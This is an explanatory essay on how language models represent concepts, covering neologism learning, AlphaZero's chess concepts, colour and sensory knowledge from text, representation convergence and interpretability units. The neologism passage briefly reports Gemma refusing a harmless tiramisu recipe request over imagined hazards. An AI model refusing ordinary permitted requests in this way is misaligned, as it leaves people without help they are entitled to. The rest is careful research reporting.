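Neurologists already describe patients as this view recommends. The Open Encyclopedia distinguishes semantic dementia, which damages stored knowledge about categories, from semantic aphasia, which damages the ability to manipulate and combine that knowledge. Someone with anomia can't name a hammer but knows what it is for, and asking whether this patient "has the concept HAMMER" would add nothing to the diagnosis.

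A similar report on a model would give separate results for defining a haiku, recognising one, writing one and correcting a faulty one. The choice of questions matters because a model can pass some of them by repeating something from its training data. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) makes this harder by asking for examples that aren't textbook ones. Beckmann and Queloz would ask which mechanism handles each task and want a record of how it typically fails. They also think researchers will need notions of understanding that aren't modelled on people.

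### New words for machine concepts

A list of human abilities could miss concepts that a machine has and people lack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin words for such concepts. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017. Its activity matched human judgements of positive and negative reviews reasonably well, but the name encourages people to assume that the network's category is the same as the human one. A new word would remind them to check where the two differ.

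Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's starting vector. To capture what Google's text-only Gemma model treats as a good answer, they had it write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the new word so that asking for an answer with this quality made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. It often gave its lowest scores to refusals, and when asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, it refused on the grounds that the ingredients might be hazardous.

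In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make Gemma 3 4B answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of them was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", without the new word, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. These models apparently associate "lack" with brevity in a way that people don't.

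An obvious objection is that English can already describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that one could also replace "house" with a description, but it would then be much harder to form "houseboat" and "courthouse". The follow-up partly supports the objection. Across seven qualities, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in the model's answers, and the model's own English descriptions of them produced 83%. However, the researchers had chosen qualities that people already have words for, so they didn't test the harder case of whether people can learn a concept they don't already have.

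### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its concepts are easier to test than a language model's because chess has a clear standard of success.

Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's vectors that distinguished the plans it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another chess network choose AlphaZero's moves, and if vectors from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than vectors from human games did. They selected positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

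Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each studied three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and finally tried four new positions per concept. Their individual scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before seeing the analysis and in 24 of 52 new positions afterward.

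In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. The provocation is a familiar trick, but here it also prepared a queen sacrifice that would fail without the weakness. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", and found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

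The study had no control group, so the grandmasters might have improved as much after seeing AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. The second set of positions may also have been easier. For one concept, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but chose a wrong one in a new position after it. Even if the lessons worked, it is unclear how foreign the concepts were, since Schut and colleagues could partly describe them in terms of space, piece activity and the opponent's plans. The concepts may be human ideas combined in unusual ways and given different priorities.

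### Whether people are more consistent

Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, as the blog post about potemkin understanding points out. The post adds that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. The blogger expects people to do better than the models but agrees that the gap needs measuring. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related objection that cognitive abilities vary by degree and differ between people, so it is unfair to collect a model's failures and ignore its successes.

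These are good reasons not to conclude from a few failures that a model lacks a concept, but they don't help defend the ordinary notion of a concept. If people also have some of these abilities without the others more often than we thought, it may be better to list abilities for people too, which is closer to Machery's position. The ordinary notion is useful for people only if having one ability makes the others much more likely, which researchers could measure in people and models with the same tasks.

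### What a list of abilities would leave out

A list of abilities can't explain why some of them are acquired together. The Open Encyclopedia describes research by Susan Carey on how children learn about division. The main step is realising that a quantity can be divided repeatedly without ever reaching zero. Children acquire this idea together with a few related ones, and the group explains many of their inferences. If we said only that a child had passed eight separate tests, we would miss why she passed them and have no basis for predicting whether she would pass a ninth.

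Supporters of the fourth view can accept this for children and still ask for evidence that a given model has anything similar. Interventions could provide it. Suppose researchers found a state involved in a model's definition of a haiku and changed it so that the model gave the pattern as 5-8-5. If the model then also wrote 5-8-5 poems and accepted them as haikus, one state would explain all three abilities, and it would be reasonable to call that state the model's concept of a haiku. If only the definition changed, the abilities would depend at least partly on different states, as BERT's handling of grammatical number depends on different states for nouns and verbs, and the list of abilities would be the more accurate description.

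## How much of sensory experience can be recovered from text

A text-only model should know little about colours, sounds and smells if words need a connection to things in the world to have meaning, but it could know a great deal if a concept consists of its relations to other concepts. Part of the disagreement arises because "knowing about red" can mean different things. It can mean knowing how red relates to other colours (for instance, that it is more like orange than like green), being able to pick out a red object, or knowing what red looks like.

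In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson published a thought experiment that separates knowing what red looks like from all other knowledge about red. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

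Nearly all the experiments on language models concern the relations among colours, or similar relations in other senses. A few concern picking out objects, but none addresses what Mary learns when she leaves her black-and-white room and sees colour for the first time.

### The geometry of colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares colour words in the text-only models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB, a standard map of perceived colour. CIELAB gives each colour coordinates for lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours on the map roughly matches how different they look to people.

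The researchers placed words on this map using a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. Each word's position was the average position of the samples people had given that name. The researchers kept the 18 most common words and took the models' vectors for them from simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red".

They then ranked all 153 pairs of words by similarity, once by the model's vectors and once by the map. For BERT's best layer, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.24. This means that, given two pairs such as red–orange and red–green, BERT and CIELAB rank them in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The FastText word embeddings scored 0.23, so most of what BERT had learned about colour, by this measure, was available from which words occur together.

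A further test shows less, though its result looks more impressive. Abdou and colleagues gave each colour sample a vector by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it, then trained a linear map to predict the sample's CIELAB coordinates. With BERT's vectors, the map explained a share of the variation 0.76 higher than when they shuffled the colours. But co-occurrence counts reached 0.70 to 0.72 on the same measure, and arbitrary vectors might have done nearly as well, because people use the same few words for neighbouring samples. The map only has to learn where the samples given each word, such as "green", lie, and it could learn that from any 18 sufficiently different vectors.

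The models' representations matched the CIELAB colour space better for warm colours, such as red and orange, than for cool ones, such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, which more often belong to objects that matter to them, while cool colours more often belong to backgrounds. Colour words that occur in many set phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well. The models were also better at grouping colours than at ordering them within a group, which they did not consistently get right. BERT, for example, put "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink", as CIELAB does.

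Everyday colour language is harder. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, used nearly a million colour names made up by visitors to a website. Text-only models matched the colour map poorly, and the match was worse for more subjective names. Yet the models were surprisingly good at comparing the same colours in words, such as by filling in "darker" between "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper". A model can evidently compare colours correctly in words even if its vectors don't form an accurate map of them.

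In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) found a clear colour wheel in the early-to-middle layers of text-only models such as Llama 3 8B that faded in later layers. They also found an arc for musical pitch, a rougher arrangement for tastes, and one for emotions that lasted through more layers. But they identified each colour by its hex code, such as #9B081A, which states how much red, green and blue the colour contains. One completion they list for this prompt reads "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is about right. They also gave pitches as frequencies in hertz. The wheel and the arc may therefore come partly from the models' ability to read numbers, rather than from what people write about colours and sounds.

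*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used ordinary descriptions instead and measured the match with CIELAB on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). On samples of 122 English descriptions, five text-only models released in 2023 and 2024 scored 0.20 to 0.26 in their best layer and 0.08 to 0.17 in their last. Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41. Those without one, such as "dull teal", never scored above 0.10.

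For three of the five models, the input layer did best in the 122-description test, before the network had added any context. This fits the theory of word embeddings, in which co-occurrence alone produces the basic arrangement. Later layers prepare the model to predict the next word, which depends little on whether teal looks more like green or grey. The colour arrangements from different languages also matched each other much better than any of them matched CIELAB, so the models seem to learn more about how people talk about colours than about how colours look.

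None of these studies intervened on the models to test whether they use the arrangement. The studies support the claim that text records some relations among colours, but not the stronger claim that a model reasons with them.

### Rating words for smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked at much more of sensory experience than colour in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who ran the reverse dictionary study.) They had four models rate about 4,442 words, using the same instructions people had received in two large surveys. Some questions were about properties that don't mention a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Others asked how much people experience something through a given sense, such as smelling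 a flower, or through actions of a given part of the body, such as the torso.

For each property, the researchers correlated each model's ratings with each person's, and each person's with every other person's. They then tested whether the model's correlations with people were lower than people's correlations with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model's were lower.

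| Model | Training data | Non-sensory properties | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The two text-only models never matched people on the senses or on movement. GPT-4 did better, but comparing it with GPT-3.5 can't isolate the effect of images, because the two models differed in other ways too. The models trained on images agreed more with people on properties related to vision, which suggests that images help. But Gemini, which was also trained on images, did no better than the text-only models at matching people on the senses and movement.

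The gap also depends on the measure. When Xu and colleagues combined the ratings and compared which words were similar overall, the two OpenAI models were only slightly less human-like for the senses than for non-sensory properties, but much less so for movement. The Google models were much worse for both.

The study measured ratings, not internal states, so a model could have the relevant information and still use the scale badly. A follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), makes this likely. It tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that also accepts images. The model's ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, so exposure to images had not helped it rate sight. After the researchers trained it further on human ratings of other words, the match between its overall arrangement of words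 and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.577, and training on sensory ratings alone also improved the ratings for movement.

The extra training supplied only numbers, without any smells or movements. The improvement could carry over to new words only if the model had already learned a good deal about what people do with the things those words name. This weakens the conclusion that text lacks the information. It also shows that a model can give human-like ratings of smells without having smelled anything, so we can't tell from a score, low or high, whether the model has the concepts.

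Models from 2026 may rate words better without such training. The best models Chlapanis and colleagues tested came fairly close to people when rating abstract words, but many of the models in the study had learned from images, so the results are weaker evidence of what text alone can supply.

### What people born blind know about colour

Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind showed a striking grasp of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. These findings contradict empiricist philosophers such as John Locke, who thought that people born blind could not understand colour.

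*Shared understanding of color among congenitally blind and sighted adults* (2020), by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, compared what blind and sighted people know about the colours of objects. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to have the same colour than two cars are. They also gave similar explanations of why objects have their colours, and drew similar conclusions about invented objects. The blind participants therefore understood why things have the colours they do, even when they didn't know what colour a thing was.

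*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed about the size, shape and skin texture of animals, but not about their colour. Yet colour should have been the easiest to learn from descriptions, because sighted people found it easiest to put into words. The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind participants worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

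These studies are good evidence that relations and inferences do not require sight, but nobody in them learned to pick out a red object by looking or found out what red looks like.

A text-only model's training text probably mentions yellow bananas more often than anyone hears about them, so the model may do better than blind people on such facts and worse on the explanations. Giving text-only models the questions about invented objects would be a fair test of this. But even if the models did well, people born blind would be an imperfect comparison, because they can touch a banana, feel the warmth of the sun, and ask someone a question. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and other senses carry some of the same information as vision. What blind people know therefore shows that colour concepts don't require seeing colours, but it doesn't show that they can come from text alone.

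### Whether text and images lead to the same representations

If text contains enough information about the visible world, a model trained on text and a model trained on photographs might end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that this happens as models become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, text and images are different shadows of one world, and models recover the same statistical picture of it from either.

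Huh and colleagues begin their argument with an idealised case in which every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one description. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their matching descriptions. Some training methods, like those for word embeddings, make the inner product of two vectors depend only on how much more often than chance the two items occur together. Such a method gives the same inner products whether it learns from the images or from the descriptions. The researchers illustrated this by building a map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs. The map looked roughly like both CIELAB and the arrangement they got from text models.

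Real text and images don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues accept that no description fully conveys the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that an idea like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. They therefore measured how far real models agree. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If two of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The score for two models is the average over all items.

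Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong or weak agreement.

Critics have since questioned both the trend and what the score measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity measures rise with model size even if the representations are unrelated. Longer vectors offer more chances of an accidental match. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model many times to see what scores chance produced. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall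 below 0.30 and the real score is 0.44, the corrected score is (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.2. After the correction, the growing agreement on overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may simply be the few other vehicles. Among millions, its nearest neighbours in a vision model are cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The agreement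 between text and images held steady only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of all items instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also broke the representations down into eigenmodes, the patterns that produce the circle of months in word embeddings. Agreement between text and images was 0.75 with the three largest eigenmodes and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The largest eigenmodes usually capture broad divisions, so one would expect this drop if text and images shared categories but arranged them differently in detail. Some of the detail is shared too, since agreement within single categories still reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models.

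The most recent evidence gives more support to the original trend, in which better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues had found that this trend levels off for newer language models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that the trend depends on the captions. The correlation between a model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with careful captions written by people and 0.46 with short captions from Wikipedia. The best pairs of text and image models scored above 0.3 for agreement, compared with about 0.5 for models trained on the same kind of data. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the objection that the agreement is coarse still applies.

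Researchers disagree about whether larger models will close the gap. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, which more scale would not change. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a proof that models converge if they learn from suitable pairs of inputs. Next-token prediction uses parts of a single document, which are poor pairs according to the paper. With better pairs, a text model with 109 million parameters agreed more closely with vision models than did language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Text may therefore contain more visual structure than language models currently extract from it.

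Some of the disagreement is about what "the same representation" means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis claims complete agreement, but its main evidence is shared neighbours, one of the weakest forms of agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar representations needn't represent the same reality, since both models might have learned the same accidental correlations.

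This evidence adds support to the claim that text conveys broad relations between colours, such as that red is more like orange than like blue, but it gives little reason to think that text conveys the fine differences between shades.

### Picking out a red object

Even if a text-only model perfectly represented the relations among colours, it might not link each word to the right colour. If colours formed a perfectly even circle, rotating it could line up "red" with green things without changing any of the relations. The real arrangement is less even. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so the relations might be enough, in principle, to match words with colours. Schnaus and colleagues, cited by Koepke and colleagues, matched images with words without any paired examples, but only for small sets of categories.

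Paired examples of pictures and text make the task much easier. Huh and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map. The combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them fairly well. Because the map was so simple, the language model must already have organised its knowledge in a way that fits the vision model's representations of images. But the researchers needed captioned pictures to train the map, and these supplied information about how text relates to the visible world that the language model had not received from text alone.

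Huh and colleagues compare learning about the senses from text to a question William Molyneux asked in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. They expect that the person could not at first but would learn quickly, and they cite a study in which blind children who gained sight did the same. Similarly, training on text would not let a model recognise red things at first, but would prepare it to learn to do so quickly.

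Another route needs no further training. Singh and Chopra's text-only models described #9B081A as "dark red" and "maroon". Such a model could probably find the red shirt in a pile of laundry if it were connected to a colour sensor that prints hex codes. The sensor would supply the missing contact with the world, but everything the model needs to interpret the readings would have come from text.

Training on images doesn't guarantee human-like colour concepts either. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven vision models with a model of how people sort colours into overlapping categories, where a colour can be partly red and partly grey. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. When the researchers removed the part that distance between colours could explain, the best model still had a correlation of 0.47 and the worst had none. Since all eleven had seen plenty of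 colours, the differences must come from their training data and methods.

### What Mary learns

In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows all the relations among colours before she leaves her black-and-white room, and she could use a suitable instrument to identify a tomato as red. Jackson concluded that she still learns a new fact when she first sees red, so the physical facts are not all the facts. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she gains only new abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight. Others hold that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

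On any of these accounts, Mary gains something from seeing the tomato that reading alone didn't give her. A closer match with CIELAB, or with human ratings of smells, therefore couldn't show that a text-only model knows what red looks like. Singh and Chopra warn against taking their results as evidence of human-like perception. Adding images to the training data wouldn't settle the question, because a system might sort red from green perfectly without having any experience of seeing them.

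It is less clear that Mary lacks the concept RED while still in the room. She can reason about red, refer to it and correct other people's mistakes about it, as many people born blind can. Some philosophers say that she already has one concept of red and acquires a second, a "phenomenal" concept, when she first sees the colour. If they are right, the question whether a text-only model could have the concept RED is ambiguous. Experiments on relations and inferences can provide evidence about the first concept but not the phenomenal one.

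## What counts as one concept inside a model

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has read about red and then sees it for the first time ends up with one concept of red or two. Researchers who look for concepts inside a network have a similar counting problem, because they first have to decide what to count. The main candidates are neurons, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's list, and manifolds such as the circle of months. (A neuron is a unit that computes a single number, and a language model has thousands of them in each layer.)

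The number of concepts in a model depends on what counts as one concept. The same model could have one circle of months, two directions that span the circle's plane, twelve list entries (one per month), and hundreds of neurons that contribute to all of these.

### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons were the obvious first choice for the unit that represents one concept, since they are part of the network's design. But many neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that although neurons are the natural units of computation, they are poor units for people trying to understand a network.

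The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions. Suppose a network has to record whether a text involves French, chess or rain, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can use three directions, each 120 degrees from the others:

- French is (1, 0).
- Chess is (−0.5, 0.87).
- Rain is (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of the text's vector with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. A text only about chess has the vector (−0.5, 0.87). Its inner products with the French, chess and rain directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the readings are 0, 1 and 0, which correctly show chess alone.

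The vector for a text about chess in France is the sum of the French and chess directions, (0.5, 0.87). French and chess each read 0.5 and rain reads 0, so the network still detects the right features, but at half strength. If a text has all three features, their directions cancel out and the vector is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

The packing therefore works if the features rarely occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about one in a hundred texts that contain any of the features contains more than one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers made a small network represent 400 features with 30 neurons, so the features had to share neurons.

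If the two numbers in the example are neurons, the first is positive for French and negative for both chess and rain, and the second is positive for chess and negative for rain. Neither neuron has a single meaning, though each of the three directions does, which is why many researchers switched from interpreting individual neurons to looking for directions.

### How a longer list splits a feature

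A sparse autoencoder is meant to find those directions without anyone saying what they stand for. It rebuilds each of the model's vectors **x** from a list of directions **d**ᵢ, using an activation *f*ᵢ for each that is either zero or positive:

**x̂** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Training adjusts the directions, the constant vector **b** and the rule for computing the activations, so as to minimise

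‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explaining each vector with few active entries, and the researchers choose its weight λ. (Some versions limit the number of active entries instead of penalising the sum.)

The penalty has a side effect, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six directions of length 1, all at right angles, and adds two of them for each object. A list with six entries can match this exactly. A list with nine entries can have one for every combination instead:

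| List | Active entries for a blue square | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 entries | blue (1), square (1) | 0 | 2 |
| 9 entries | blue square (1.41) | 0 | 1.41 |

Both lists rebuild the vector perfectly, but training favours the longer one because its penalty is smaller. That list has nine entries, although the network has only six features. It also doesn't show that the network combines colours with shapes freely, which matters to anyone who thinks concepts must be recombinable. The information isn't lost, since the directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but no single entry stands for blue.

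Real lists also change as they get longer. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, a short list had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A longer list had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. On its own it might be harmless, as when a biologist divides birds into owls and finches. Some researchers hoped to find the network's true features by making the list long enough.

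Leask and colleagues tested that hope on two text-only models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They reasoned that a true list would be unique and complete, and that its entries would not break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they added entries from a longer list to a shorter one. If an entry only repeats what the shorter list contains, adding it makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information is counted twice. If adding the entry improves the reconstruction, the shorter list was missing something.

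Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 list, 657 had no close counterpart in a list of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The shorter list's average error was 2.70 on texts where this entry was inactive and 3.29 on texts where it was active. The longer list's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Doubling the length kept reducing the error up to 98,304 entries, so these results don't show how long the list should be.

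To test whether entries break down further, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It rewrote the entry for Albert Einstein as a sum of parts, including ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The entry for the Android operating system had mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities among its parts. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

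This is good evidence that the lists are not canonical, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental than the whole. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, and beginning with E describes only Einstein's name. A model could well have a concept of Einstein that shares directions with related things and also has a part of its own. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the length of the list to suit the task.

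### Circles, layers and subspaces

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a circle of months in several ways. With four entries, pointing in both directions along the two axes, it can produce a month at 30 degrees by activating one entry at 0.87 and another at 0.5. With twelve entries, it can give each month its own. Both sets of entries can rebuild the months on the circle, but no single entry represents the cycle of the year. Researchers have to recover the cycle from how the entries are arranged. Joshua Engels and colleagues did this for the days of the week in GPT-2, where a cluster of entries together traced out a loop.

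Both the circle and the points on it could plausibly count as concepts. People have a concept of January and a concept of the year's cycle, and know how the two are related. A point on the circle is the better candidate for JANUARY, and the whole circle for the cycle.

Curves are therefore not a serious problem for the idea that networks build representations by adding directions. According to a July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its research on the insides of models, a feature may need two or more dimensions and still behave linearly, meaning that combining features adds their vectors and strengthening a feature lengthens its vector. Most existing methods need only small changes to handle such features, but researchers have to start again if features don't behave linearly.

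The survey by Lee and colleagues gives examples of both kinds. Text-only models such as GPT-J and Llama 3 8B arrange numbers along a spiral when they add. Small recurrent networks studied by Róbert Csordás and colleagues store an item's position in a sequence in concentric layers, like an onion. The second case is harder to fit with the view that a vector's length shows how strongly a concept is present, because lengthening the vector can change which position it encodes. Lee and colleagues also point out that two studies may use the same name for different features. For example, "gender" is the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and a bias that appears in sentences about nurses in another.

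A model sometimes seems to represent one relation in several subspaces. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how four text-only models represent membership in a larger category, such as Tokyo being in Japan or a dolphin being a cetacean. They fitted linear maps from the vector for each item to the vector for its category, and used these to find a direction for each category. The information that affected the models' answers lay in a different subspace for each of five domains (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics), though the subspaces had similar internal arrangements. Whether a model has five concepts of belonging to a larger category or only one therefore depends on whether we count subspaces or arrangements.

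Their results also show why a readable direction is not enough. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category 80% of the time, but editing the vectors along those directions made the model prefer a new category only 12% of the time.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can explain a model's output as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's entries can.

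Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of the text-only model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition, much of which came from an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. After Cammarata retrained it with newer design features, keeping the size and data the same, 99% to 100% of them did. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They didn't mix unrelated features, which superposition predicts will happen when a network is short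 of space.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures in language models as the result of neurons coming to detect new things related to what they already detected. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these, though they might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the end result.

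In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they set to zero the weakest 92.2% of activations within the groups of neurons the model had selected, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. To find each neuron's roles in the network, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the rest, but some had several, including a neuron for Colorado that was occasionally used for tornadoes.

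The main reply concerns how sparse this really is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each of those neurons might have a clear function, so this doesn't refute Cammarata, but a list of 286,000 functions would do little to explain one word.

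Even when a model's neurons are easy to interpret, there is still superposition in the token vectors they add to. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token's vector has 4,096 numbers. The model has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and each adds to that vector along its own fixed direction. That many directions can't all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so some of them must overlap.

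### One neuron and two Johns

Researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that they should have looked instead at what the neuron contributes when it fires. They explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so it moves the token's vector along the same line whatever made it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

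One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a text-only model. The neuron helps produce the word "John" whether the prompt is about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

This neuron fires on text about both computer security and the Bible, so it appears to combine unrelated meanings, but its one effect on the output is to promote "John". The 1% figure describes outputs, so it doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

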